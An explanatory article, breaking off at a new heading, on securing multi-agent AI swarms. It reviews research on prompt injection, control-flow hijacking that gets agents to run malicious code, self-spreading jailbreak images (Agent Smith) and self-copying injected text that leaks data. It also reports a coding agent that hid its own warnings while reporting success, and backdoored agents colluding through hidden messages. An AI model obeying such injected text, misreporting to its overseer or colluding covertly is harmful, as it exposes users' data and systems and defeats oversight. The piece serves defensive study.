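# Security of AI agent swarms, and how large numbers of agents can be authenticated

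## What an agent swarm is, and what securing one involves

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that coordinate without a central planner. An agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. Each agent acts on what it can see for itself, and influences the others by writing to them or leaving data in storage they share. The usual alternative is an orchestrated system, in which one agent or program assigns tasks to the others and collects the results.

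An agent swarm is a multi-agent system. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through direct messages or by changing a shared environment. He argues that securing each agent separately does not secure the network, because some threats arise only from the way agents interact. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as finding out who sent a message and deciding what the sender may do, but in a swarm nobody is in charge of it.

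### Ten agents and two hundred contracts

Suppose a company wants to use ten agents to search 200 contracts for any that let a supplier raise prices without notice. In an orchestrated system, another program, the orchestrator, gives each agent twenty contracts. The agents read them and report back, without needing any information about each other. The orchestrator merges the ten reports, finds no result for contract 57, and sends an agent to look again.

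In a swarm, no one assigns contracts to the agents. They have the folder and a shared list. Each agent picks a contract that no other agent has claimed, writes its name beside it on the list, reads the contract and notes what it found. If an agent records the clause in two contracts from the same supplier, others may turn to that supplier's remaining contracts first, and the search changes direction although no agent decided it should. Two agents may also read the same contract at the same time. If an agent crashes after claiming contract 57, the contract may stay marked as "claimed" until another agent happens to check.

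Both systems have to decide which agent reads what, which findings to believe, and when the job is finished. The orchestrator makes these decisions itself with access to all the reports, while the ten agents in the swarm split these decisions among themselves, each with only part of the information.

### Where the word comes from, and how it came loose

The term "swarm" came to AI from robotics, which borrowed it from insects. Martinoli, in *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*, credits Gerardo Beni, Suzanne Hackwood and Jing Wang with introducing "swarm intelligence" in 1989, in work on simulated self-organising robots. Later writers widened it to any algorithm modelled on insect colonies. Ants and termites build mounds and organise raids with no central coordination, and engineers wanted machines to do the same. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, names robustness as one of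 the attractions, since an ant colony keeps working when it loses individuals or when part of it is destroyed. This robustness is useful in rescue robots, but it also makes a misbehaving swarm harder to shut down.

Şahin defines swarm robotics as the study of how to design many relatively simple, physically embodied agents so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions. As yardsticks, he proposes that the robots should be autonomous, numerous (he thinks most people would accept 10 to 20 as a swarm), mostly alike, weak at the task on their own, and able to sense and communicate only nearby. He also warns that people tend to attach a new term like this to existing approaches "with little thought over whether it really fits".

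In 2024 OpenAI published an experimental framework named Swarm, described as "lightweight multi-agent orchestration" (quoted in *ClawArena-Team*, 2026), which it has since replaced with another product. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) complain that such frameworks "appropriated" the word "swarm". They used OpenAI's framework to rebuild two classic swarm algorithms, including Boids, a simulation of flocking in which each bird steers by its neighbours according to three rules. The framework could imitate swarm-like behaviour, but the language-model birds kept together less well than the hard-coded ones. With three birds, five time steps and thirty trials, the hard-coded version ran in 3.53 seconds and the language-model version in 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long. Each "agent" in the language-model version was a prompt that carried out one of the steering rules,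 rather than a bird.

Researchers use "swarm" in opposite senses. The older sense is a group of agents with no leader, and a newer one is a group that works in parallel under a central orchestrator. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a leaderless test called SwarmBench, in which each agent sees a five-by-five patch of a grid and can send a short anonymous message to nearby agents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a test of how well a model directs others. It defines an "Agent Swarm" as hierarchical. A single orchestrator plans the work, creates subagents as it goes along, and combines their results. It also chooses each subagent's role, underlying model, tools and instructions. The paper uses "swarm behaviour" to describe several subagents running at once on a task that benefits from it.

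Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, belongs with the second SwarmBench. Moonshot AI's product page, *Agent Swarm*, describes a main agent that directs up to 300 sub-agents. It also describes a showcase task similar to the contract search, in which the swarm turned 40 PDFs into a 100-page literature review by giving each writing agent a chapter. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the arrangement to a football team whose coach "sees the whole field, sets the strategy, and assigns tasks". Şahin had used robot football as his example of what mostly falls outside swarm robotics, because somebody gives the players their different roles beforehand.

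Journalists use the term even more broadly. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, describes a swarm as any group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which would also include the orchestrated contract search.

### A test to apply

Product names are a poor guide to whether a system of agents is a swarm, so it is better to ask who assigns the work, who sees all the messages, and who can stop an agent. If the answer to all three is the same party, the system is orchestrated. If the answer is "nobody" or "each agent for itself", it is a swarm.

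Kimi Agent Swarm does not qualify as a swarm on the first question. The answer to the second is slightly less clear. Moonshot AI explains that each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and passes only its key conclusions to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator receives reports from every sub-agent but does not see all their work. The orchestrator or Moonshot, which runs the service, can presumably stop a sub-agent. That could change, because *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) mentions a research preview, Claw Groups, that brings people and other vendors' agents into the work, and Moonshot has no obvious means of switching off an agent that runs on someone else's computers.

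The answers can also differ within one system. It is common for agents to plan as a swarm while a single organisation can shut them all down. If the ten contract readers all run on the company's own servers, its technicians can turn them off in a minute even though nobody assigns their work. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 divided the tasks among themselves, as CBS News reports, but belonged to a single developer.

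### Working without a coordinator

The harder case is when every agent has its own operator, model and memory. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) sort such systems into three patterns by how the agents divide a task and hand it over.

The first is the shared board, or blackboard, which is the method the contract list uses. Agents post pieces of work to storage that they can all read, without addressing them to any particular agent. Any agent with the right abilities can claim a piece and write the result back. Ants do something similar when they lay scent on a path and other ants follow it, but scent evaporates, whereas a false entry stays on the board until somebody removes it. A board that every member reads also fits poorly with Şahin's criterion of local communication. It removes the need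 for a central planner, but the board is itself a central object that an attacker can target, as Laws and colleagues point out.

Agents can instead negotiate. The ten readers might bid for batches of contracts, each stating how well it handles, say, German-language documents, and then debate the doubtful clauses until they agree. Laws and colleagues consider this pattern resistant to malicious members because no single agent controls how the group divides the task. However, negotiation is slow and expensive because every round takes time and uses tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

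In the remaining pattern, which they call hop-by-hop, work passes from one agent to the next. The company gives all 200 contracts to one agent, which reads those it can handle, adds its findings, and forwards everything to the neighbour it judges best suited to the rest. The next agent does the same, until one judges that no work remains and sends the answer back. In some designs the route is fixed in advance, while in others each agent chooses the next from a register of the other agents' declared capabilities. This pattern requires little communication and keeps the agents independent of one another, and no agent ever holds the whole plan.

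With a separate operator behind every agent, the test gives these answers:

| Way of working | Who assigns work | Who sees all messages | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrated | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, or at least it sees every report | The orchestrator can drop it from the job |
| Shared board | Each agent claims its own | Everyone with access to the board | The board's keeper can lock it out |
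| Joint negotiation | The group, by agreement | The agents that take part in the talks | The others can refuse its bids |
| Passing work on | Each agent chooses the next | Nobody | Its neighbours can route around it |

In all four rows, only the agent's operator can switch it off. Other parties can only stop dealing with it, and to do that they must be able to recognise it.

### The vocabulary of trust between agents

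Authentication means checking that a message or request comes from the party it claims to come from. A hotel receptionist who compares a guest's face with a passport is authenticating the guest. AI agents do not reliably require such checks. In the grid games of Ruan and colleagues, all messages were anonymous, yet in several tasks the messages an agent had received predicted its next move better than what it could see around it. This statistical finding, from models dating from early 2025, shows that anonymous messages influenced the agents, but not that agents would believe anything.

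Authorisation follows authentication and determines what an authenticated party may do. The hotel guest's key card opens one bedroom and the gym, but not the safe. In an orchestrated system of the kind Gao and colleagues describe, the orchestrator is the natural place for this decision because it already picks the tools of every subagent it creates. In a swarm, the decision has to be made elsewhere.

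Digital signatures are the standard tool for authenticating messages. Each agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The agent computes a signature from the message and its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A signature is like a wax seal from a ring that only one person owns, but it also depends on every character of the message, so changing a single word makes the check fail.

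A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party, that the key belongs to a particular agent, much as a passport is a government's statement that a face goes with a name. The members of a swarm can also do without a central authority and vouch for one another's keys, an arrangement known as a web of trust. Issuing and checking certificates takes more work as the number of agents grows.

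A stolen certificate is useless without its private key, but a bearer token works for whoever holds it. If one of the contract readers pastes its access token onto the shared list, every agent that reads the list gains the access that the token grants.

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A temp on the first day of a job might be fooled in the same way by a note in the in-tray that says "the boss says to pay this invoice today". Agents are vulnerable because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and a contract can contain a sentence that looks like an instruction.

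In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by creating many false identities, like a restaurant owner who writes fifty positive reviews under fifty names. The attack matters wherever a group's decisions depend on how many members support them. Extra agents are easy to create. In one showcase example, Moonshot AI's system started 300 agents to find the leading YouTube creators in 100 niches.

A Byzantine agent is a member that may behave in any way, including telling different members different things. For example, a friend who tells half the party that dinner is at seven and the other half that it is at eight is Byzantine, and causes more trouble than one who doesn't turn up. There are exact limits, under stated conditions, on how many Byzantine members a group can tolerate, and these belong with the discussion of voting.

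### A valid signature from a dishonest agent

Suppose that agent 4 posts "contracts 41 to 60: clause not present", and the signature is valid. The other agents know that somebody with agent 4's private key signed exactly these words. If the key has a certificate, they also know that a third party has vouched that it belongs to agent 4. They can't tell from the signature whether contracts 41 to 60 really lack the clause, just as a pharmacist can confirm that a doctor signed a prescription without learning whether the dose is right.

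That same valid signature can arise in several ways. Agent 4 may belong to one of the suppliers and have joined in order to lie. It may instead have been honest until it opened contract 43, which contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to report the whole batch as clean. In that case, it obeyed the instruction and signed the report with its own key. Or someone may have copied Agent 4's key. Laws and colleagues include the first two cases in their attacker model, in which an attacker may be hostile from the day of joining or may take over a good agent while it runs. Identity checks cannot catch the second case, because the agent's identity has not changed.

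Signatures expose an outsider who poses as agent 4 and anyone who alters its message on the way. Laws and colleagues stress that they don't expose a member that follows every rule of the protocol but returns a wrong answer, or hands the work to an agent that cannot do it. Tighter authorisation can limit the harm agent 4 does by restricting it to reading the folder and writing on the list. But its job is to write findings on the list, so it can still write a wrong one.

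A signature still helps with an investigation afterwards. When the missing clause is discovered, agent 4's operator cannot plausibly blame the entry on another agent unless the key has leaked, and an investigator knows to start with the documents that agent 4 had read. This works when there is a visibly false statement to trace. Schroeder de Witt describes a case without one, in which two agents with hidden backdoors post innocuous remarks on a shared message board, conceal a second conversation inside them, and use it to agree on how to deceive a human user. Both agents could validly sign every post with their own keys.

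## How a system's layout changes the damage one bad agent can do

If agent 4 signs a false report about contracts 41 to 60, the damage depends on which agents read the report and what they do next. Both depend largely on the system's layout, meaning which agents send messages to which others and which ones decide the next step. Experiments don't show that swarms are generally less secure than orchestrated systems, even though an orchestrated system has a central agent that might notice the lie. In some experiments the group with no coordinator was the safest, and the ranking changed with the task and the type of attack.

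### One liar among six

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, tested groups of six agents, one of them an attacker, in five layouts. These were a chain, where each agent talks to the next; a ring, which is a chain with its ends joined; a branching tree; a star, with one agent at its centre; and a fully connected group, where every agent hears every other. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent first answered a question alone, then read its neighbours' answers and reasons and answered again, for ten rounds in all. The attacker gave a wrong answer and made up plausible reasons for it. No agent assigned work to the others, so even the star was closer to a swarm than to an orchestrated system.

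The questions were 153 factual statements to check, 127 multiple-choice questions of common sense and 113 maths problems. The table gives the percentage that the five honest agents got right in the first round and in the tenth:

| Layout | Facts | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Ring | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
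| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Fully connected | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

With one liar, the star lost 28 percentage points on the factual statements and the chain lost nine. The star lost between four and just over six points in each of the first four exchanges but less than half a point in the last, so the error spread quickly and then levelled off. In maths, no layout lost more than five points, perhaps because an agent can redo a calculation for itself.

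Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected groups are more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. They point to the star, which lost 29.7% of its starting accuracy. Yet the fully connected group, which had the most links, did better than the star, the tree and the ring on facts and came first in maths. One possible reason is that each honest agent heard from four other honest agents as well as the liar, whereas an agent with few neighbours may hear little besides the lie.

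The content of the message also mattered. Groups resisted attackers that spread prejudice or dangerous instructions much better than they resisted plain falsehoods. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the safety training of the individual agents and to how the group pools its answers. A false statement about a price clause wouldn't trigger that training, because the statement isn't offensive.

### Why a chain can be the safest layout or the weakest

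An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the opposite order. The researchers took six existing multi-agent programs, each with two to five agents, and made one agent in each faulty. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging other models' answers, all scored out of 100. Chain programs lost 23.7 points on average, flat ones, in which the agents all talk to each other, lost 10.5, and hierarchical ones, with one agent above the others, lost 5.5.

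Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested different kinds of chain. In the test by Yu and colleagues, every agent had the whole question and formed its own answer before hearing the others'. In the chains that Huang and colleagues tested, one agent analysed the problem, the next wrote the code and another tested it, so each agent depended on what the previous one had produced. If ten agents each read all 200 contracts and compare answers along a chain, they can correct one that lies. If instead one agent copies out the clauses, the next translates them and a third writes the summary, the later agents can't recover a clause that the first leaves out. Huang and colleagues similarly attribute the success of the hierarchical programs to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer and being able to choose between them.

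Their figures probably overstate the advantage of a hierarchy. They compared six finished programs that differed in roles and instructions as well as layout. One of the two chain programs and one of the two flat ones did only the programming task, where faults did the most damage (22.6 points on average), while both hierarchical programs did all four tasks. The paper's conclusion also gives the hierarchical loss as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.5 in its results.

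A chain is also easier to repair than these losses suggest. One of the programs, a chain of three agents, solved 76.2% of the programming problems when all its agents worked properly, and 43.3% when the coder had faulty instructions. When Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the work it received, the score rose to 70.7%. Adding an agent that inspected and corrected all messages instead raised it to 74.4%, and using both measures raised it to 75.0%. A swarm has no natural place for an inspector that reads everything, but it could use the first measure, which recovered most of the loss.

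In a hierarchy, a faulty agent can do more damage if it gives instructions than if it carries them out. When Huang and colleagues moved the fault from an agent that did the work to one that gave instructions, programming scores fell by a further four to five points in both programs where they tried this. An agent that only follows instructions will have trouble noticing that they are wrong.

### What each agent gets to see

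In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared the same four specialist agents in three layouts, a comparison Huang and colleagues could not make. In the star, an orchestrator gave each specialist its instructions. In the chain, the specialists passed work along in a fixed order, and in the mesh they talked directly with no agent in control. All the agents were honest, and the attacker was the user, who asked the system to do something harmful. The experiment therefore measured how layout affects whether a system refuses harmful requests, not how far one bad agent's influence spreads.

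With GPT-4o, the systems completed these percentages of the harmful tasks:

| Layout | Web browsing (100 tasks) | Programming (160 tasks) | Desktop use (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star, with an orchestrator | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, without an orchestrator | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

In web browsing, the leaderless mesh did better than both the orchestrated star and the lone agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this is because every agent in the mesh saw the whole request and could refuse it. A specialist in the star saw only its own step, such as filling in one box on a web page, and one step rarely looks harmful. In programming, the chain was worst. Its agents designed, coded, reviewed and tested in that order, so a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification when it reached the later agents. The desktop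 results rest on very few cases, since 4.5% of the 44 tasks is two and 15.9% is seven.

The mesh also completed fewer of the harmless browsing tasks, 81.0% against 97.6% for the star. When Hagag and colleagues let the mesh's agents read a full shared record of what the others had done, the mesh caught up with the star on these tasks, and its rate of harmful completions rose only slightly, from 7.0% to 8.0%. The same change lowered the mesh's rate of harmful completions in programming from 20.6% to 15.0% but raised it on the desktop from 13.6% to 18.2%. Shared memory lets an agent notice a harmful pattern, but it also gives the agents more of what they need to carry out the harmful task.

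Better-trained models reduced most of these differences. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks in any arrangement and none of the programming ones, whereas Qwen3-VL, a model with weaker safety training, went from 9% alone to 40% in a star with two specialists. For openly harmful requests, the choice of model can therefore matter more than the layout. This may not hold for deception, because Hagag and colleagues did not test hostile members or prompt injection. A model that refuses to help with fraud may still accept another agent's false summary of a contract.

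### How a document reaches an agent it should never reach

An orchestrator has a weakness of its own, because it acts on what its helpers report. Suppose the orchestrated contract search has one agent that opens files and another that can run programs on the company's computers. A supplier sends a file containing a malicious program and a fake error message that the file will open only if someone runs it. The file-opening agent reports the error. The orchestrator's job is to get round obstacles, so it asks the other agent to run the file, and the supplier's program runs with the company's permissions.

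The supplier had no right to give orders to the agent that runs programs, and never contacted it. A trusted helper took the order from the file and passed it to the orchestrator, which passed it to that agent. If all three agents had signed their messages, every signature would have been valid. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

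In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) call this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes which agent acts next. They tested it on three widely used frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a malicious web page, and the attack counted as successful if the system tried to run a program that would give an outsider control of the computer. Success rates averaged 45 to 64%, depending on the framework and how it organised its agents. Individual rates ranged from 2% for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 100% for one AutoGen arrangement with GPT-4o-mini. The averages are only approximate, because the paper gives 58% for that AutoGen arrangement, while the plain mean of the four models' rates is about 77%.

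The models' caution did little to prevent this. GPT-4o never ran such a program when asked directly, yet systems built on it ran the program in 58 to 90% of the web tests. Older prompt injections, which target a single agent rather than the coordination between agents, worked 1% of the time or less. In several runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code. But it reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warnings, and the orchestrator told it to go ahead.

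Removing the orchestrator doesn't solve the problem. The AutoGen arrangement that reached 100% was a fixed rotation, in which the agents take turns and none chooses who goes next. Like the orchestrated versions, it had an agent that could run programs and that acted on the others' reports. In the leaderless contract search, the file-opening agent could write "contract 57 needs running" on the shared list, and any agent with the right permission might pick up the job.

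Newer defences have another model check whether each message between agents serves the user's original goal. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha et al. got past such checks even when an advanced model carried them out. They blame vague definitions of serving the goal and the checker's limited view of what is going on. They also argue that safety and usefulness conflict here, which fits the contract example, since running a file in order to open it does serve the goal of reading it. Their own defence, ControlValve, maps which agent may call which, sets rules for each call, and blocks everything else. If the map has no route from the file-opening agent's reports to the agent that runs programs, the supplier's trick fails. But somebody has to draw and enforce the map, and it isn't clear who would do this in a swarm whose agents belong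 to different operators.

Other defences change the layout while the system runs. G-Safeguard, by Wang et al. (2025), looks for suspicious patterns in the network of messages and alters the links between agents, which recovered over 40% of the performance lost to prompt injection. It analyses the whole conversation, which most agents in a swarm never see. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TopoSHIELD* that reshaping the links reduced toxic output by 58% on GPT-4o while the system still completed over 90% of its tasks.

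### Attacks on a shared board

An attacker who can post to a shared board can reach every agent that reads it, without needing a link to each one. *Terrarium* (2025), a test framework for systems of this kind, lets researchers plant a malicious agent, tamper with the communication, or give agents goals that conflict with the task, and observe the effects under controlled conditions. Its design is deliberately simple, and it is meant for laboratory use rather than real deployments.

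*SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes two kinds of attacker. One is a member of the group, and the other controls shared equipment, which could be the board. A dishonest member can post a false entry under its own name, as agent 4 did. Whoever runs the board can do things that no member can, such as hiding an entry from some readers. Signatures would let agents detect a changed entry but not a hidden one, because an agent that never sees an entry has no signature to check.

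Removing the attacker also doesn't undo the damage. Yang and colleagues point out that by the time someone finds the source, other agents may have copied the false information into their own notes or acted on it. In the contract search, someone would have to delete agent 4's entry and then find every agent that skipped contracts 41 to 60 because of it. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test this kind of recovery less directly than prevention.

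### Checking whether the group caused the harm

Suppose a poisoned contract makes the ten readers send the company's prices to a supplier. A single agent with the same file and permissions might have done the same. Repeating the attack without interaction between the agents would show whether that interaction contributed. Yang and colleagues argue that many studies skip this step, and so mistake a weakness of individual agents for a weakness of the group.

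If the lone agent leaks the prices just as often in the repeat, the problem was already present without the group. If it leaks them less often, or leaks fewer of them, interaction made the problem worse. The harm may also disappear, for instance when an attacker splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces that only a group puts back together. Some harms, such as a secret agreement between two members, require more than one agent. To study these, the researcher has to keep the group and change the relationship in question, for example by cutting the link between the two members.

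Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the attack had a single-agent version, but researchers tested that version in only six. In 36, an overlapping set, researchers needed to vary a relationship between the agents, but did so in 12. The survey also warns against comparing success rates between studies, because one may count successful messages, another compromised agents and another whole runs. The 31% that Hagag and colleagues measured for the star layout is therefore not directly comparable with the 45 to 64% that Triedman and colleagues reported.

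Hagag and colleagues also tested a single agent, so their result is relatively solid. With GPT-4o, harmful browsing tasks were more likely to succeed in the star than with the single agent, but not in the mesh. Yu and colleagues kept the agents and questions the same and changed only the links, so their comparison also isolates the effect of the layout. The hijacking experiments are harder to interpret because Triedman and colleagues compared their attack with direct requests and older injections only in multi-agent systems. A single agent that could both open files and run programs might have believed the fake error message too. Their results show that putting cautious models into a group doesn't make the group cautious, but they don't show how much of the danger comes from the group.

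### Six agents or twelve hundred

Nearly all this evidence comes from very small groups. Huang and colleagues used two to five agents, Yu and colleagues used six in their main test, and the AutoGen systems that Triedman and colleagues hijacked had about five. *AgentSafe* (2025) tests a defence on four to ten agents arranged in chains, rings, trees and fully connected groups. Only 18 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined state exactly how many agents took part. By comparison, Moonshot AI advertises up to 300 sub-agents, and about 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident.

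Adding honest agents may not dilute a liar's influence. When Yu and colleagues added them, accuracy fell in one example from 75.0% to 74.9% and then to 71.1%. (The paper calls this layout a star, but 75.0% is its result for the tree.) In *AgentSafe*, the gap between protected and unprotected groups widened as the number of agents rose towards ten. Neither result is strong evidence of what would happen in a group of hundreds.

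In the small experiments, one agent in six was an attacker. They cannot show whether the fair comparison in a swarm of 1,200 is 200 attackers, which is the same share, or one attacker, which is less than a tenth of one per cent. If influence depends on the attackers' share of the group, one liar in a large swarm hardly matters. But the starting share may not matter much if each agent that believes the lie repeats it to others.

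Real swarms may also gain and lose members as they work. Membership stayed fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents, all under one administrator. None tested what happens when unknown agents join partway through. Self-spreading attacks such as Agent Smith are an exception to the small swarm sizes, because researchers have simulated them with far more agents.

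## Agent Smith, a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent

One attacker can affect even a very large swarm if every agent that receives the attack passes it on. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated this with a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model do something its safety training should prevent. An attacker normally has to deliver a jailbreak to each model separately, but in this simulation the jailbreak is a picture that the agents send each other in ordinary conversation.

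### How one picture passes between agents

Each simulated agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that reads text and images. Each agent had an invented name, hobby and personality. It kept a record of its last three exchanges and an album of up to ten pictures. When the album was full, each new picture replaced the oldest one.

In every round, the simulation paired all the agents at random and made one agent in each pair the questioner. The questioner described a picture to discuss, and a search program pulled the best match from the questioner's album. The questioner then asked about that picture, its partner answered, and the picture went into the partner's album.

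The attack relies on this exchange of pictures. Gu and colleagues took an ordinary picture and altered either all its pixels slightly or only a thin border. They tuned the changes so that the search program would choose this picture whatever the questioner had described, and so that both agents would produce a harmful sentence when shown it. The partner then has the picture in its own album and passes it on when its turn comes to ask, so the attacker only has to plant the first copy.

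Tuning the picture required 512 conversation records from an earlier run without an attack. It also required access to the inner workings of the model and the search program, both of which anyone can download.

### When the infection grows and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation of the kind used for infectious diseases:

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\,c_t\,(1-c_t)}{2}$$

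- $c_t$ is the share of agents that carry the picture at the start of round $t$.
- $\beta$ is the chance that a questioner with the picture passes it to a partner without it.
- $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture during a round.

A carrier misbehaves in a given round with probability $\alpha$, so the share of agents that visibly misbehave is $\alpha c_t$.

The first term counts the carriers that keep the picture. To derive the second, suppose $N$ agents form $N/2$ pairs. In a share $c_t(1-c_t)$ of the pairs, the questioner has the picture and the partner doesn't, and a fraction $\beta$ of those pairs produce a new carrier. Dividing the number of new carriers by $N$ gives the second term. The 2 appears because a carrier can pass the picture on only when it asks, which is half the time.

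Subtracting $c_t$ from both sides gives the change in one round:

$$c_{t+1} - c_t = c_t\left[\frac{\beta(1-c_t)}{2} - \gamma\right]$$

When very few agents carry the picture, $1-c_t$ is close to 1, so the infection grows only if $\beta > 2\gamma$. In that case, the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, where the bracket equals zero. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, the bracket is negative at every level of infection, so the share falls towards zero.

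Gu and colleagues illustrate this with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. If 1% of agents carry the picture at first, then after one round 0.9% still have it and 0.4 × 1% × 99%, or about 0.4%, are new carriers, for a total of 1.3%. Repeating the calculation gives the middle column below. The other columns show a perfect attack, in which every possible transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, and a case in which carriers lose the picture quickly.

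| Round | β = 1, γ = 0 | β = 0.8, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.8, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 41.1% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 91.9% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 59.2% | 0.1% |

The middle column levels off at 75%. It rises by less than three percentage points in the first five rounds, so someone watching the swarm might easily miss the outbreak while it is small.

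### From 256 agents to a million

Gu and colleagues tested 256 agents, starting with the picture in one album. By round 16, 94% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once when conversations were short and similar, and 88 to 92% had done so when the agents played their characters and talked more freely. Both figures passed 99% by round 24. Jailbreaking one agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds. The researchers also tried plain written instructions, both inside a picture and as text, but these infected no agents.

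The researchers' largest simulation had a million agents, and the picture infected almost all of them in 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's opening figure describes a single starting agent, but to save computing time the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 albums, about one in a thousand. By their formula, a perfect attack starting from one album would take only about 14 more rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population. Calculating the spread round by round from their equation gives 17 more.

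### Which assumptions real swarms meet

All the agents in the main simulation ran the same model, as the agents in one company's swarm may well do. Agents with separate operators often run different models, but mixing models didn't stop the attack. When half the agents ran LLaVA and half ran InstructBLIP, another open model, a picture tuned against both still infected nearly all of them. A bigger obstacle to the attack is that companies such as OpenAI don't publish their models' inner workings, although Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures tuned on open models also misled Google's Bard.

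Few real swarms mix at random. An infection would spread more slowly if the ten contract readers talked only to their neighbours, and faster if they all read one shared list.

In the simulation, every agent also used the same search program and automatically stored each picture it received. Most agent software won't match this setup exactly, but some is more exposed because it loads certain files in full every time it starts, so an attacker's text in those files doesn't have to be selected by a search.

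The basic simulation did not filter the pictures. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues randomly flipped, resized and compressed them, as ordinary software might. The attack still infected about 90% of the agents when the attacker had prepared for these changes and altered the picture more strongly.

### Text that copies itself

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that written instructions can spread from agent to agent. The attacker hides text in a document, email or web page. The text makes an agent drop its task, gives it a job that suits its tools, and has it copy the whole text into its output for the next agent. The text also includes a kind of notepad, to which agents add data as they pass it on. In the contract search, the agent that opens a poisoned contract would pass the text to one with access to the company's price database, which would add the prices. An agent that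 can run programs would then send them to the attacker.

Lee and Tiwari tested this on systems that handled documents in a fixed order, using GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, attacks succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents saw everything. A version that didn't copy itself struggled to get past the second agent. GPT-4o recognised and ignored the attack more often than GPT-3.5, but once infected it also carried out the instructions more accurately. The difference in accuracy may help explain why text failed on LLaVA, since a text keeps spreading only if each model reproduces it well enough, whereas software copies a picture exactly.

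They also built a simulated town in which agents running GPT-4o met in random pairs, much as in Agent Smith. Starting with one infected agent, a town of ten was fully infected by turn 4.7 on average, and a town of fifty by about turn 10.7. The larger town had five times the population but took little more than twice as long, which fits Gu and colleagues' prediction that infection time grows logarithmically with population.

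For each conversation, the town's agents recalled only three memories, chosen by age, relevance and an importance score that GPT-4o assigned. The infection depended on writing the attack text to get a high importance score. When the text wasn't written this way, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. In terms of the infection equation, the agents forgot the text faster than they passed it on.

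*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used contagious text to jam a group of agents. An infected agent gives the same useless reply every turn, and the reply puts its neighbours into the same loop. Across five layouts and four models, this blocked 57 to 98% of the agents. A simpler instruction to repeat an action and ask others to do the same blocked 32 to 82%. The star layout jammed fastest, in about four turns.

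CORBA's advantage was less consistent when all the agents shared one conversation. With five AutoGen agents on GPT-3.5, the simpler instruction blocked 74% and CORBA only 22%. The groups were small, with at most ten agents. Still, the attack text contains no request that looks dangerous, so safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse it.

### A worm on software that people use

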